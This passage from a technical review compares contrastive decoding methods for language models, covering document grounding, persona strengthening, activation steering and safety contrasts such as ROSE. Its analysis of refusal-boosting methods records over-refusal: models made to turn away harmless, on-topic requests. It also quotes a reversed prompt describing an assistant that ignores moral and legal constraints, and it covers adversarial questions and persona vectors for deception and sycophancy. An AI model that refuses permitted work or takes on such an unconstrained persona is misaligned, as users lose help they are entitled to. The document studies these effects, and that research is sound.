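*AdaCAD* (2024) calculates the guidance strength for each token from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two predictions lie from their average. The divergence ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 1 bit for predictions with no tokens in common. On questions where the document and the model's memory agreed, CAD lowered accuracy by about 24% compared with greedy decoding, while AdaCAD roughly matched greedy decoding. On NQ-Swap, AdaCAD beat greedy decoding by 11.2%. The highest guidance strength in each answer averaged 0.45 on NQ-Swap and 0.28 on the questions without conflict.

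However, the divergence is small when a model largely ignores the document, which is when the document's influence most needs strengthening. In the World Cup table it is about 0.04, below the 0.47 needed to change the answer. This may be why AdaCAD is safer than CAD but corrects less. Across six models, Lee and colleagues found that CAD raised scores by 7.8 points on documents that contradicted the model's memory and lowered them by 2.1 points on ordinary documents. AdaCAD raised scores by 3.2 points on the contradicting documents and by 0.1 points on the ordinary ones.

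Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, added two more signals: how much the document reduces the model's uncertainty, and the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. They reported that Llama 3 8B averaged 71.7% with CoCoA on six question-answering tests, compared with 60.4% with greedy decoding. Jiang and colleagues used five tests, including four of those six, and got 23.5% for CoCoA and 35.4% for greedy decoding.

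Small software details may explain part of this disagreement. By default, CoCoA's released code stops the model from ending an answer too soon. When Tao and Agrawal removed this restriction, CoCoA's accuracy with Ministral-3-8B on questions with helpful documents rose from 22.9% to 57.0%. The published formula is also puzzling, because it only blends the two predictions, which corresponds to an α between −1 and 0. If the memorised answer is more likely than the document's answer in both predictions, it is also more likely in any blend of them. Yet CoCoA raised Llama 3 8B's score on NQ-Swap from 47.8% to 79.2%. Jiang and colleagues classify CoCoA as a method that goes beyond the prediction made with the document, which would fit this gain better.

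Their own method, adaptive regime routing, can move in either direction. α is positive if the most likely token has a higher probability with the document than without it. Otherwise α is negative, which moves the result back towards the model's memory. The divergence sets the size of α. But confidence is only a rough guide to truth. In the World Cup table, the document lowers the highest probability from 0.80 to 0.60, so this method would move towards the outdated "Two". With Paris and Lyon, moving towards memory would be right. Across the four base models in the main comparison, the method raised accuracy with wrong documents from 1–5% to 16–33%, but it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on the standard NQ test from 60.4% to 48.4%.

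Tao and Agrawal mostly choose between the two predictions instead of combining them. Their method uses the prediction without the document when the two are similar and that prediction is confident. Otherwise, it uses the prediction with the document if that one is confident, and applies a contrast only in the remaining cases, about 1% to 2% of tokens. Removing the contrast hardly changed the results in a test with 100 questions of each type, so nearly all of the benefit came from choosing between the predictions. The size of that benefit is uncertain because, on the distracting passages with Llama 3.1 8B, the method scores 66.0% in the main results but 30.0% at the same settings in the paper's test of different thresholds.

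Lee and colleagues instead changed what the reference leaves out. Removing a document usually also removes the instruction to use it, so they contrasted the two separately:

guided = target + 1.0 × (target − opposite instruction) + 0.5 × (target − other document)

Every term is a log-probability. One reference includes an instruction to ignore the passage and use the model's own knowledge, and the other replaces the passage with one from another question. Swapping the passage typically changed the predictions 22 times as much as reversing the instruction did. The instruction mattered mainly when the passage contradicted the model's memory, so the method can strengthen the instruction's effect with little change on ordinary passages.

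This method gained 7.2 points on contradicting documents and 0.8 on ordinary ones. On ordinary documents, it spoiled fewer correct answers than CAD did (3.7% versus 7.1%). Lowering the temperature produced almost no gain. A stricter instruction to follow the passage raised the NQ-Swap score by 3.4 points, and guidance added another 6.5. These results are better evidence for the contrast than most studies provide. The method takes about three times as long as ordinary sampling. It also makes models more likely to repeat false answers from a document, which the tests count as correct. Lee and colleagues therefore advise checking documents from sources outside one's control.

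*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a broader comparison, was less favourable to adaptive methods. It tested seven ways of changing how models use documents, including two adaptive contrastive decoders. Each technique's average gain across correct, conflicting and irrelevant documents was close to zero on NQ and on a fact-checking test. One decoder, ACD, did better with irrelevant documents but worse with conflicting ones. *CUB* did not include CAD or the 2026 methods, but their results show the same trade-off. A fixed positive strength makes most sense when the document is known to be reliable and the model tends to ignore it.

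### Turning a user profile up or down

The extra context can also describe the user. In *Context Steering*, He, Pandey and colleagues (2025) compared predictions with and without a sentence such as "I am a toddler" and used the difference to control how strongly answers reflected that sentence. They write the guidance strength α as λ. Values between −1 and 0 weaken the sentence's influence, −1 removes it, and values below −1 move the answer away from the profile.

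Llama 2 7B Chat's ordinary explanation of Newton's second law to a toddler mentioned a toy car and a "super cool secret code". At α = 3 the explanation became a string of giggles and exclamations, and at α = −3 it was a formal definition. Strong negative guidance could also introduce errors. With the profile "I got a D in elementary school science", α = −3 produced the claim that the second law is "also known as the law of torque".

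Subtracting a profile has a different effect from adding its opposite. He et al. found that subtracting a profile of low ability in science had a weaker effect than adding a profile of high ability. There are many ways to sound unlike a beginner besides sounding like an expert.

In their user study, 15 people each rated how well 70 film descriptions, generated at strengths (α) from −1 to 3, fitted a stated taste. Ratings rose with strength, with a rank correlation of 0.67. For a comedy fan asking about *Blade Runner 2049*, the answer at α = 1 was that the film isn't a comedy, while the one at α = 3 described humorous exchanges between its androids. Participants rated personalisation, not accuracy, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better answer. On a separate science test, accuracy fell by 4.6% at α = 3.

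Asking the model several times to make its answer more personal also reliably increased personalisation. Guidance took less compute, even with its second pass, because each new request lengthens the conversation the model has to process.

### Inferring the strength from a text

He and colleagues also ran the method in reverse, to estimate how strongly a profile had shaped an existing text. If all the strengths under consideration are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

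p(α | text) = p(text at strength α) / Σ p(text at each strength)

In the earlier example of the six-year-old, "dunno" has a probability of 0.05, 0.20, 0.47 and 0.70 at strengths of −1, 0, 1 and 2. Dividing each by their sum gives these strengths probabilities of 4%, 14%, 33% and 49%, so the reply suggests that the persona had a strong influence. The reply "1538" suggests the opposite, since α = −1 gets a probability of 53%. For a longer text, the method multiplies the probabilities of all its tokens before comparing strengths.

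A profile can introduce a topic as well as a trait. For example, a sentence about being bad at science makes all scientific words more likely, including those an expert would use. He et al. therefore recommend contrasting two opposite profiles when inferring the strength, so that the topic's effect cancels out.

They applied the reverse method to hateful tweets that only imply their message. For each tweet, the method chose the possible statement that made the tweet most likely. With two possible statements about Black people, its accuracy was 82%, compared with 50% for asking a language model directly, 88% for humans and 50% for guessing. With three statements about immigrants, the corresponding figures were 47%, 37%, 64% and 33%, and with two about Muslims they were 60.5%, 62%, 63% and 50%. The method's advantage is therefore clear only for the statements about Black people. Its estimates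 of how strongly a tweet expressed its message also matched three people's ratings better than a language model's direct ratings did.

### A wrong source sentence or one changed detail

Translation systems sometimes produce fluent text that has little to do with the original, or translate into the wrong language. Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, used the model's predictions for a randomly chosen sentence as one reference and its predictions when asked for the wrong language as another. A translation that is just as likely for an unrelated sentence probably doesn't reflect the original.

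They subtracted a multiple of the reference probability from the target probability, instead of subtracting logits. The result can never exceed the target probability, so a nonsense token cannot rank first just because the reference gives it an even lower probability.

Across 57 translation directions, mostly between languages with little training data, the share of translations that barely overlapped with a human version fell from 7.3% to 1.2% for one model and from 5.6% to 1.8% for another. Quality fell slightly for English, French and German, where such failures were already rare. Using the random sentence alone increased the first model's accidental translations into English from 260 to 375 out of 57,684, but adding the wrong-language reference reduced them to 88.

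*Surfacing Biases in Large Language Models using Contrastive Input Decoding* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2023) looks for bias by changing one detail of the input. In one example, flan-T5 completed a sentence about why an aspiring doctor had failed an interview. Under greedy decoding, the model's explanation was that the applicant was too nervous, whether the applicant was "she" or "he". With a strong contrast between the two versions, the model wrote that she "wore the wrong outfit to her interview" and that he lacked the required skills and experience.

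Their formula multiplies each token's probability by exp(λΔ), where Δ is its probability with the original input minus its probability with the changed one. In a similar test about a software developer, they compared common men's names from Egypt and the US. Without a contrast, raters judged 10% of flan-T5's explanations for the Egyptian names to be biased, and at λ = 10 they judged 45% to be biased. Raters found no bias in its explanations for the US names at either setting. They judged all of GPT-2's explanations for the Egyptian names to be biased, even without a contrast.

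The contrast deliberately exaggerates differences, so 45% isn't an estimate of how often a user would see a biased answer. Yona and colleagues also measured how much contrast (λ) it takes to make the two continuations clearly different in meaning. If a small λ is enough, the changed detail has a strong effect on the model's predictions. By this measure, flan-T5 was quite sensitive even to changes in syntax.

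## One system prompt against another: strengthening a persona

A chat model's default assistant manner tends to show through whatever role a system prompt assigns. In the opening example of *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, a model playing a six-year-old knows the melting point of iron. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this manner by subtraction. As in Sanchez and colleagues' chatbot experiment, the target condition has a custom system prompt, such as "You are a 6 year old child", and the reference has a default one, such as "You are a helpful assistant". The contrast is therefore what the custom prompt changes about an assistant's answer.

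Mu and colleagues left the system prompt out of the reference. A default prompt probably gives a more reliable reference, because it resembles the chat model's post-training data.

Dong and colleagues tested five open-weight models on five benchmarks, without a plausibility filter. They used greedy decoding throughout, so sharper sampling can't explain the results.

### Weak students and strict instructions

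The largest effects came from a test in which the model played a student who is either good or bad at school arithmetic. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Weak, α = 0 | Weak, α = 1 | Weak, α = 2 | Strong, α = 0 | Strong, α = 1 | Strong, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88.0 | 46.5 | 30.0 | 91.0 | 89.5 | 83.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 91.0 | 31.5 | 11.0 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 75.5 |
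| Qwen-2.5-32B | 94.5 | 44.5 | 21.5 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 83.5 | 75.5 | 65.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 19.0 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 81.5 |

With the prompt alone, the Qwen models solved almost as many problems in the role of a weak student as in the role of a strong one. Guidance made the gap much larger. Dong and colleagues present this as something that standard prompting cannot do, but without guidance Olmo solved only 19% of the problems in the weak role, and Llama solved 43%.

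The strong student also got worse in every model at α = 2, by 7.5 to 18 points. Guidance at this strength therefore harms arithmetic even when the persona calls for good arithmetic, and some of the weak student's mistakes may come from the same effect.

IFEval tests whether a model meets precise requirements, such as writing at least 300 words without commas. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o move these requirements into the system prompt. At α = 1, strict accuracy rose by 8.5 points for Llama and by 1.1 to 2.5 points for the other four models. These gains average 3.1 points, although Dong and colleagues give 5.2 in the paper's text. They also write that models with lower starting accuracy benefited most, but Qwen-2.5-7B started lowest, at 63.8%, and gained only 1.2 points. At α = 2, four of the five models did worse than without guidance.

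Guidance made the result depend less on how the prompt was worded. Dong and colleagues tested five wordings of the requirements on Qwen-2.5-7B. Accuracy ranged from about 57% to 64% without guidance and from 65% to 69% at α = 1. The gains ranged from 1.2 to 11.6 points, although Dong and colleagues give 5.4 to 7.2 in their text. The wordings with the lowest accuracy without guidance gained the most.

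Another benchmark, Prompt-Steering, adds statements about a persona's views or character to the system prompt and measures how far the model's answers to a questionnaire move. With one statement, α = 2 raised the score of Qwen-2.5-7B from 0.60 to 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1. Five statements without guidance raised it to 0.85. In the main results, the longer prompt beat guidance with a single statement for all five models, without needing a second pass. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper's breakdown by topic gives the same model scores of 0.77 and 0.82.

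Stronger wording is an alternative that takes even less compute. *PsyPlay* (2025), a system for role-playing agents, sets the intensity of a personality with the words "a bit", "very" and "extremely". The stronger words raised the share of successful portrayals, and "a bit" lowered it. Three words offer much coarser control than a number, but a study of guidance should include them as a baseline.

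### Subtracting the opposite instruction

OffTopicEval restricts a model to one of 21 domains, such as medicine, and checks whether it answers questions within the domain and refuses others. Some off-topic questions are adversarial, meaning they are worded to trick the model into answering.

Dong and colleagues tried two reference prompts here. One was the default assistant prompt. The other explicitly described the fault by specifying an overly helpful assistant that answers everything regardless of its role. The table shows results for three of the models, in percent, with α = 2 wherever guidance is used.

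| Model and reference | On-topic answered | Off-topic refused | Adversarial refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no guidance | 98.9 | 17.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, default prompt | 43.9 | 80.7 | 30.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, opposite prompt | 97.1 | 55.3 | 3.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, no guidance | 53.3 | 65.5 | 35.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, default prompt | 25.1 | 86.0 | 62.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, opposite prompt | 76.1 | 54.2 | 24.1 |
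| Qwen-2.5-32B, no guidance | 90.4 | 51.9 | 17.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, default prompt | 73.1 | 78.6 | 43.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, opposite prompt | 93.6 | 64.6 | 15.9 |

The paper's text describes on-topic acceptance as stable or rising with the default reference, but in its main table, acceptance falls in all five models. Llama's had already fallen to 72.5% at α = 1. At that strength, Llama refused 43 more of every 100 off-topic questions, but also 26 more of every 100 questions it should have answered, so much of the apparent improvement was a general increase in refusals.

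Subtracting the opposite prompt was far more selective. At α = 3, Llama refused 45 more of every 100 ordinary off-topic questions and only 3 more of every 100 on-topic ones. The two prompts differ mainly in whether the assistant should keep to its role, so the contrast between them probably includes fewer irrelevant differences. A custom prompt and a generic assistant prompt also differ in subject matter, tone, and how much they mention refusing.

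But the opposite prompt also has a weakness. Four of the five models refused fewer adversarial questions, and the exception, Llama, refused only 4.8% of them. Dong and colleagues' table contradicts their claim that the benefit is especially clear on these questions. Perhaps the push that makes the model readier to answer real on-topic questions also makes it readier to answer those that only look on-topic. The contrast made Qwen-2.5-7B answer more questions of every kind.

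The benchmark's overall score is the harmonic mean of on-topic acceptance and the average of the two refusal rates. By this measure, the default reference did better on the three largest models, with best scores of 57 to 69 against 50 to 59 for the opposite prompt. The default reference did much worse on Qwen-2.5-7B and about equally well on Llama. A developer who minds turning away real customers might still prefer the opposite prompt.

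### Why opposed personas need more guidance

Dong and colleagues found that the best strength was usually 0.5 to 1 for formatting instructions and 1 to 2 for behaviour that conflicts with the assistant's training, such as refusing to help. The arithmetic of guidance predicts this pattern. Take two candidate tokens, one typical of the assistant and one typical of the persona. Let b be the logarithm of the odds in favour of the assistant's token under the default prompt, and let c be the amount by which the persona prompt lowers it. The persona prompt alone leaves b − c, and guidance leaves b − (1 + α)c. The persona's token therefore wins when

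α > b/c − 1

Suppose a default assistant's odds of using a comma over the alternative are 2 to 1, and an instruction to avoid commas divides these odds by 10. The instruction then makes the alternative more likely without any guidance. Now suppose the default odds of the right answer to a sum over a wrong one are 10,000 to 1, and the weak-student prompt divides them by 50. The right answer is still favoured by 200 to 1, and α has to exceed 1.35 before the wrong answer becomes more likely. With the same prompt, higher default odds take more guidance to reverse.

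Strengthening a persona can cause mistakes because α multiplies every difference between the two predictions, including differences unrelated to the persona's purpose. In one step of a calculation, the default prompt might favour the right digit by 100 to 1, while the persona prompt happens to make a wrong digit four times as likely relative to the right one. The right digit then leads by 25 to 1 with the persona prompt alone, by about 6 to 1 at α = 1 and by 1.6 to 1 at α = 2, and loses its lead at about α = 2.3. Other steps start with smaller margins, and one wrong digit can spoil the whole solution. This is probably part of what happened to the strong student.

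The experimental support for the pattern is weaker than it looks, because several of the benchmarks can't detect too much guidance. They count lower accuracy as better for a weak-student persona, and a larger persona effect as better on a questionnaire, so they favour the highest strength tried. OffTopicEval penalises errors in both directions. With the default reference, the best of the three strengths tried there was 0 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 1 for Llama and 2 for the other three models. Dong and colleagues recommend starting between 0.5 and 1 and going higher only if the model still doesn't follow the prompt. That seems sensible, as long as someone also checks the model's other abilities.

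A persona can also be used to improve answers, as when a prompt tells the model that it is an expert mathematician. Such prompts help on some questions and hurt on others, so it isn't clear that amplifying the persona is right. *Persona Switch* (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2026) instead generates each step both with and without the persona and keeps the version with the larger gap between the top logits. The paper reports accuracy gains of up to 5.13%.

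### Paired prompts and mixtures of contrasts

Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PromptCD*, turned the subtraction of an opposite prompt into a general recipe. For any behaviour, the user writes a positive prompt that asks for it and a negative prompt that asks for a competing behaviour. Each token that passes the plausibility filter then gets the score

log p(positive) − γ log p(negative)

with γ = 0.5. This may look like a weaker contrast than guidance at α = 1, but the two rank tokens in exactly the same order. Multiplying the score by 1 + α gives the guidance formula if α = γ/(1 − γ). A γ of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 therefore corresponds to an α of 0.25, 1 or 4. The two versions differ only under sampling, where the PromptCD score at γ = 0.5 spreads the probability more widely, like guidance at α = 1 with a temperature of 2.

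In one of their examples, a prompt nearly changes the model's answer. Llama 2 7B received the false statement that the official language of France is English, with a prompt to follow it. The logit of "English" rose from 12.2 to 17.1 and that of "French" fell from 19.3 to 17.6, so "French" was still 0.5 higher. With the earlier logits as the reference, the contrast would be 4.9 for "English" and −1.7 for "French", and a guidance strength of 0.08 would be enough to put "English" ahead.

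Bi and colleagues tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on Natural Questions with altered documents and measured how often the answer agreed with the document. They also tested two prompts from earlier work that tell the model to rely on the document. The table's last two columns show how much of the gain a well-written prompt achieved without a contrast.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Better of the two prompts | PromptCD |
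|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43.4 | 74.6 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.9 | 74.4 | 72.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.2 | 73.4 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.4 | 82.6 | 90.4 |

For the Llama models, the prompt accounts for nearly all of the gain or more than all of it. For Mistral and Qwen, the contrast seems to add substantially to it. On all four models, PromptCD also gave the memorised answer less often than either prompt alone.

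The paper also reports gains in honesty and safety. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, Llama 3 8B's score rose from 32.0% to 49.2%. Llama 2 7B's rate of safe responses to adversarial requests rose from 40.6% to 96.7%. These comparisons don't include the positive prompt on its own, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the contrast and how much from asking the model to be honest or safe.

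On Llama 2 7B, the middle strength was best for all three kinds of behaviour. The honesty score, for instance, was 39.6 at γ = 0.2, 46.8 at 0.5 and 44.9 at 0.8. With the second pass, each token took 1.65 to 1.79 times as long to generate.

Removing the filter badly damaged the output. Bi and colleagues counted how often the output contained either the document's answer or the memorised one, as a sign that the model was still producing sensible text. The share was between 78% and 92% with the filter, about the same as in ordinary decoding, and between 31% and 62% without it. Dong and colleagues used no filter and saw no comparable damage at α = 1. If Bi and colleagues sampled their answers, the flatter distribution may explain the difference, because it leaves more probability on nonsense tokens.

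A user may also want to strengthen several qualities at once. *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (Fu, Hou and colleagues, 2024) proposed multi-objective contrastive alignment (MCA) for this. MCA uses an expert prompt and an adversarial prompt for each objective, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or humour. To write these prompts, Fu and colleagues first had a language model generate increasingly good and increasingly bad answers over three rounds, using a reward model (a model trained to score answers) to select the best and worst. They then had a language model describe how the best answers differed from the worst.

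The user gives each objective a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of a token that passes the filter is proportional to

Σ wᵢ × p(token | expert promptᵢ) / p(token | adversarial promptᵢ)

This formula adds the ratios, whereas guidance with several references multiplies them. Suppose one pair of prompts makes a token ten times as likely and another makes it a tenth as likely. With weights of 0.5 each, the weighted sum is 5.05, so the token gains a lot. Multiplying the ratios, each raised to the power of its weight, would give 1, and the two effects would cancel. Adding can therefore favor a token that serves one objective very well, even when it strongly conflicts with another. That seems risky if one of the objectives is safety.

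On one of their two datasets, Fu and colleagues used a single adversarial prompt for all three objectives, asking for useless, unsafe and monotonous answers. The formula then reduces to a weighted average of the expert predictions, divided by one shared reference.

Reward models also scored the results. When MCA targeted one objective at a time, Phi-2, a small model, improved from 1.43 to 1.76 on helpfulness and from −0.53 to −0.20 on harmlessness. The average score of a Llama 2 7B model already trained with reinforcement learning for these objectives rose much less, from 2.73 to 2.83. Mu and colleagues similarly found that guidance added little after good training. Mixing the expert prompts without subtracting anything gave a worse trade-off between the objectives, which suggests that the contrast matters.

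These scores are rough, since the reward models agreed with human preferences in only 73% to 78% of cases. Fu and colleagues also found that the helpfulness reward increasingly followed answer length as they refined the prompts, so they stopped after the third round. With an extreme weight of 0.9 on harmlessness, Llama 2 7B replied "Hi there." when asked how to injure someone. The reply scored high on harmlessness even though it neither refused nor addressed the question.

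### Adding a direction to the model's activations

Activation steering also uses a difference between two prompts, but applies it inside the network. As a model processes a token, each layer produces activations, long lists of numbers that the next layer takes as input. In a common version, researchers collect these activations while the model answers questions under prompts that encourage a trait, and again under prompts that discourage it. They average each set of activations and subtract the second average from the first to get a persona vector. During later conversations, the software adds a multiple of this vector to the activations at one layer.

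Steering uses a vector computed before the conversation starts, so it needs only one pass per token and no persona prompt. Guidance takes two passes but computes a new contrast for every context, so a persona can affect an arithmetic question and a greeting differently. Anyone running an open-weight model has access to the logits that guidance requires and the activations that steering requires, though steering also takes some preparation to find a suitable layer and strength.

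The results of steering depend heavily on the kind of persona. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering with a plain persona prompt for 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. A language model rated from 0 to 100 how strongly each answer showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Prompt | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 69.4 | 71.3 |
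| Persona types, such as a pirate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

A vector can make a model more outgoing, but it doesn't work well for a role that depends on particular knowledge or vocabulary. The answers were also less coherent, averaging 49 with steering and about 88 with prompts, and their relevance to the question fell from around 80 to 44. These averages probably make steering look worse than it would at a well-chosen strength, because the experiments included very large multiples of the vector. As with PromptCD, moderate strengths worked best.

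*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) obtained better results by steering only personality traits. On PersonalityBench, a set of questions about everyday situations, persona vectors scored 9.60 with Llama 3 8B, compared with 9.61 for fine-tuning, 9.43 for a prompt describing the trait in detail and 8.39 for a prompt with a single adjective. Most of the advantage over prompting therefore disappears when the prompt is detailed.

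Some traits hardly responded to their vectors. Ratings for self-interest rose only from 7.7 to 20.8 out of 100, while ratings for carelessness rose from 2.8 to 96.2 at the same strength. Feng and colleagues attribute the weak response to safety training. Conflict with the default assistant persona can't be the whole explanation, since carelessness conflicts with it just as much.

Better ways of steering may overcome some of these problems. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, looked for the strongest expression of a trait that kept average coherence at 75 or above. For an "evil" persona on Qwen3-8B, ordinary persona vectors reached a score of 3.3, while a small additional network, trained on examples of such personas, reached 71.5. But the ordinary vectors did slightly better for sycophancy and hallucination on the same model. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation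 Steering* (2026) describes a method that removes the parts of a vector that the trait shares with other traits. In longer conversations, this method performed as well as a system prompt, while other steering methods drifted.

Combining a vector with a persona prompt can reduce accuracy. In *Facet-Level Persona Control by Trait-Activated Routing with Contrastive SAE for Role-Playing LLMs* (2026), adding a prompt to an ordinary persona vector cut accuracy on Mistral-7B from 76.9 to 38.5. But a vector built from features that a separate network disentangled worked better with the prompt than without it.

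No good study directly compares guidance with activation steering for personas. Dong and colleagues did not use steering as a baseline, and Bas and Novak, like Feng and colleagues, compared steering with prompting and training but not with guidance. An indirect comparison through the prompt baselines favours guidance for roles that require knowledge, because guidance keeps the persona prompt in the context. The studies' models, tasks and measures differ too much to support further conclusions.

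The largest gap in the evidence for guidance is coherence. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found that persona vectors could make text incoherent while scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by less than half a percent for most personas. IFEval scores also declined too late to serve as a warning. Limiting the change to three attention heads, small components that move information between tokens, reduced the damage. Dong and colleagues measured IFEval scores but not coherence, so their guided personas may have had problems that the benchmarks missed.

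### A stronger persona or a caricature?

Strengthening a persona makes it more accurate only to the extent that the prompt alone leaves it too weak. In the invented example of the six-year-old, guidance at α = 2 raised the probability of "dunno" from 20% to 70%. If real six-year-olds would say "dunno" 20% of the time, any guidance makes the imitation worse. If they would say it 47% of the time, α = 1 is about right and α = 2 is too much. With too much guidance, the model overuses the words that best distinguish a child from an assistant, at the expense of the many ordinary words that both use.

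Dong and colleagues' readability benchmark is the best available test because a model can overshoot or undershoot its target. The model writes as a person of a given age, and the Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the school grade of the text from the length of its words and sentences. The table shows results for Qwen-2.5-7B. The two results for eighteen-year-olds come from different wordings of the prompt.

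| Persona | Target grade | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-year-old | 2 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Twelve-year-old | 7 | 12.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Eighteen-year-old, first wording | 12 | 15.2 | 13.8 | 12.9 |
| Eighteen-year-old, second wording | 12 | 12.1 | 8.7 | 8.4 |

Guidance brought the twelve-year-old and the first eighteen-year-old close to their targets. The second eighteen-year-old was already on target, and guidance made it write at an eighth- or ninth-grade level. The same thing happened in all five models, where this persona's text was 1.6 to 3.3 grades too simple at α = 1. By this measure, guidance exaggerated the persona into a caricature, and no single strength would have suited both wordings of the eighteen-year-old prompt.

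Averaged over eight personas, the error still shrank in every model. Dong and colleagues highlight a reduction of nearly half, but that was for Qwen-2.5-14B at α = 2. The other models' errors shrank by 10% to 25%. With Qwen-2.5-7B, α = 1 made the text simpler for all eight personas. Most of them needed simpler text, but the college graduates' text was already slightly too simple. The contrast therefore seems to have mostly removed the assistant's formal style, whatever the age in the prompt.

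The weak student has no such target. A real pupil who struggles with arithmetic gets easy problems right and makes recognisable mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit. The benchmark counts only correct answers, so a model that writes random numbers would rate as an excellent weak student. A score of 11% shows that guidance can suppress an ability, but someone building a simulated pupil to train teachers would need to compare its mistakes with those of real pupils.

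Judges who rate how well an answer fits a persona may reward exaggeration. In a test by Feng and colleagues, a language model compared steered and unsteered replies in role-played conversations. The steered replies won 74% to 92% of comparisons for expressing the intended traits, but only 48% to 61% for the depth and relevance of their content. The ratings in He and colleagues' user study may also have rewarded exaggeration.

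One remedy is to calibrate the strength separately for each persona. Jin and colleagues point out that a given steering coefficient does not correspond to a fixed change in behaviour, and the two eighteen-year-olds show that the same is true of α. They measure how strongly a trait appears at several settings, fit a rising curve through the results, and read off the setting for the desired level. On new questions, the average score then missed the requested level by 4.7 to 6.2 points out of 100. For sycophancy on Qwen3-8B, requests for 20, 40, 60 and 80 produced scores of 13, 37, 56 and 81.

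The same procedure could set α, given a measure of the persona and a realistic target for it, but some targets would still be out of reach. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, 14 to 22 of the 28 requests were within range, depending on the model. In the readability test, Llama without guidance came closest to a six-year-old's grade level, at 1.9 grades too high.

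## Safe against unsafe prompts: contrast as an alignment method

Developers usually make a chat model safe by training it to refuse harmful requests. Contrasting two of the model's predictions can add to this protection while the model runs. One prediction comes from a prompt that asks for safe behaviour, and the other from a prompt that asks for the opposite or from no prompt at all. Amplifying the difference favours words that the safety prompt makes more likely, such as the "Sorry" that opens a refusal.

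Suppose a reply can begin only with "Sorry" or "Sure". The table shows the probability of "Sorry" for four requests. The safe prompt is the target condition, the unsafe prompt is the reference, and α = 1. The probabilities under the two prompts are invented.

| Request | Safe prompt | Unsafe prompt | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| Harmless, but contains the word "kill" | 25% | 5% | 68% |
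| Harmful, and the prompts make no difference | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Harmful, and the unsafe prompt triggers refusals | 70% | 90% | 38% |

Guidance turns probable compliance with the plainly harmful request into a refusal. It also makes the model refuse the harmless request, which is over-refusal. If the two prompts lead to the same prediction, guidance has no difference to amplify. If the unsafe prompt itself makes the model refuse, guidance makes a refusal less likely.

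### ROSE: subtracting a reversed prompt

The target condition in *ROSE Doesn't Do That* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2024) is Llama 2's default system prompt, which asks for helpful, honest and safe answers. The reference is a reversed prompt that describes a dishonest assistant that has to answer every question, "ignoring religious, moral, and legal constraints". ROSE subtracts 0.5 times the reference logits from the target logits. As with PromptCD, this ranks tokens in the same order as guidance at α = 1.

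The experiments covered ten models with 7 to 20 billion parameters from the Alpaca, Vicuna, Chinese-Alpaca, InternLM and Qwen families. The baseline was greedy decoding with the same safety prompt, so neither sharper sampling nor the prompt can explain the gains. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got a safe response, as judged by ChatGPT.

| Test and model | Reversed prompt alone | Safety prompt alone | ROSE |
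|---|---|---|---|
| DangerousQA, Alpaca-7B | 24.0 | 69.0 | 76.5 |
| DangerousQA, Alpaca-13B | 18.0 | 71.5 | 85.0 |
| HarmfulQA, Alpaca-7B | 36.8 | 66.7 | 75.5 |
| HarmfulQA, Alpaca-13B | 26.4 | 60.3 | 74.3 |
| XSTest (unsafe part), Alpaca-7B | 63.0 | 76.5 | 88.0 |
| XSTest (unsafe part), Alpaca-13B | 47.0 | 74.5 | 85.5 |

The safety prompt increased safe responses more than the contrast did. Without a system prompt, Alpaca-7B responded safely to 25% of the DangerousQA requests. The prompt raised that rate by 44 percentage points, and ROSE raised it by another 7.5.

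It is less clear whether the reversed prompt has to describe harmful behaviour. Zhong and colleagues also tried a nonsense prompt about a pineapple-scented juggler as the reference. On CValues, a multiple-choice test of responsible answers in Chinese, subtracting the predictions made under this prompt raised Alpaca-7B's score by 2.9 points, compared with 3.7 for the reversed prompt. Most of the reversed prompt's gain on this test therefore seems to come from amplifying the safety prompt against any reference, whatever its content. But on SafetyBench, a larger multiple-choice test, the reversed prompt raised scores by 1.2 points in Chinese and 0.5 in English, while the nonsense prompt made no difference in Chinese and lowered the English score by 0.6.

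ROSE did not make the models less useful on the two general tests. MMLU scores rose by 0.1 to 0.2 points. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday instructions, Alpaca-7B's win rate rose from 37.3% to 43.2% and Vicuna-7B's from 48.2% to 52.8%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the reversed prompt also brings out poor answers to ordinary questions, so subtracting its predictions helps there too. The paper does not report over-refusal, because it gives results only for XSTest's 200 unsafe questions and omits the 250 harmless ones designed to detect it.

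### Self-CD: subtracting the safety prompt

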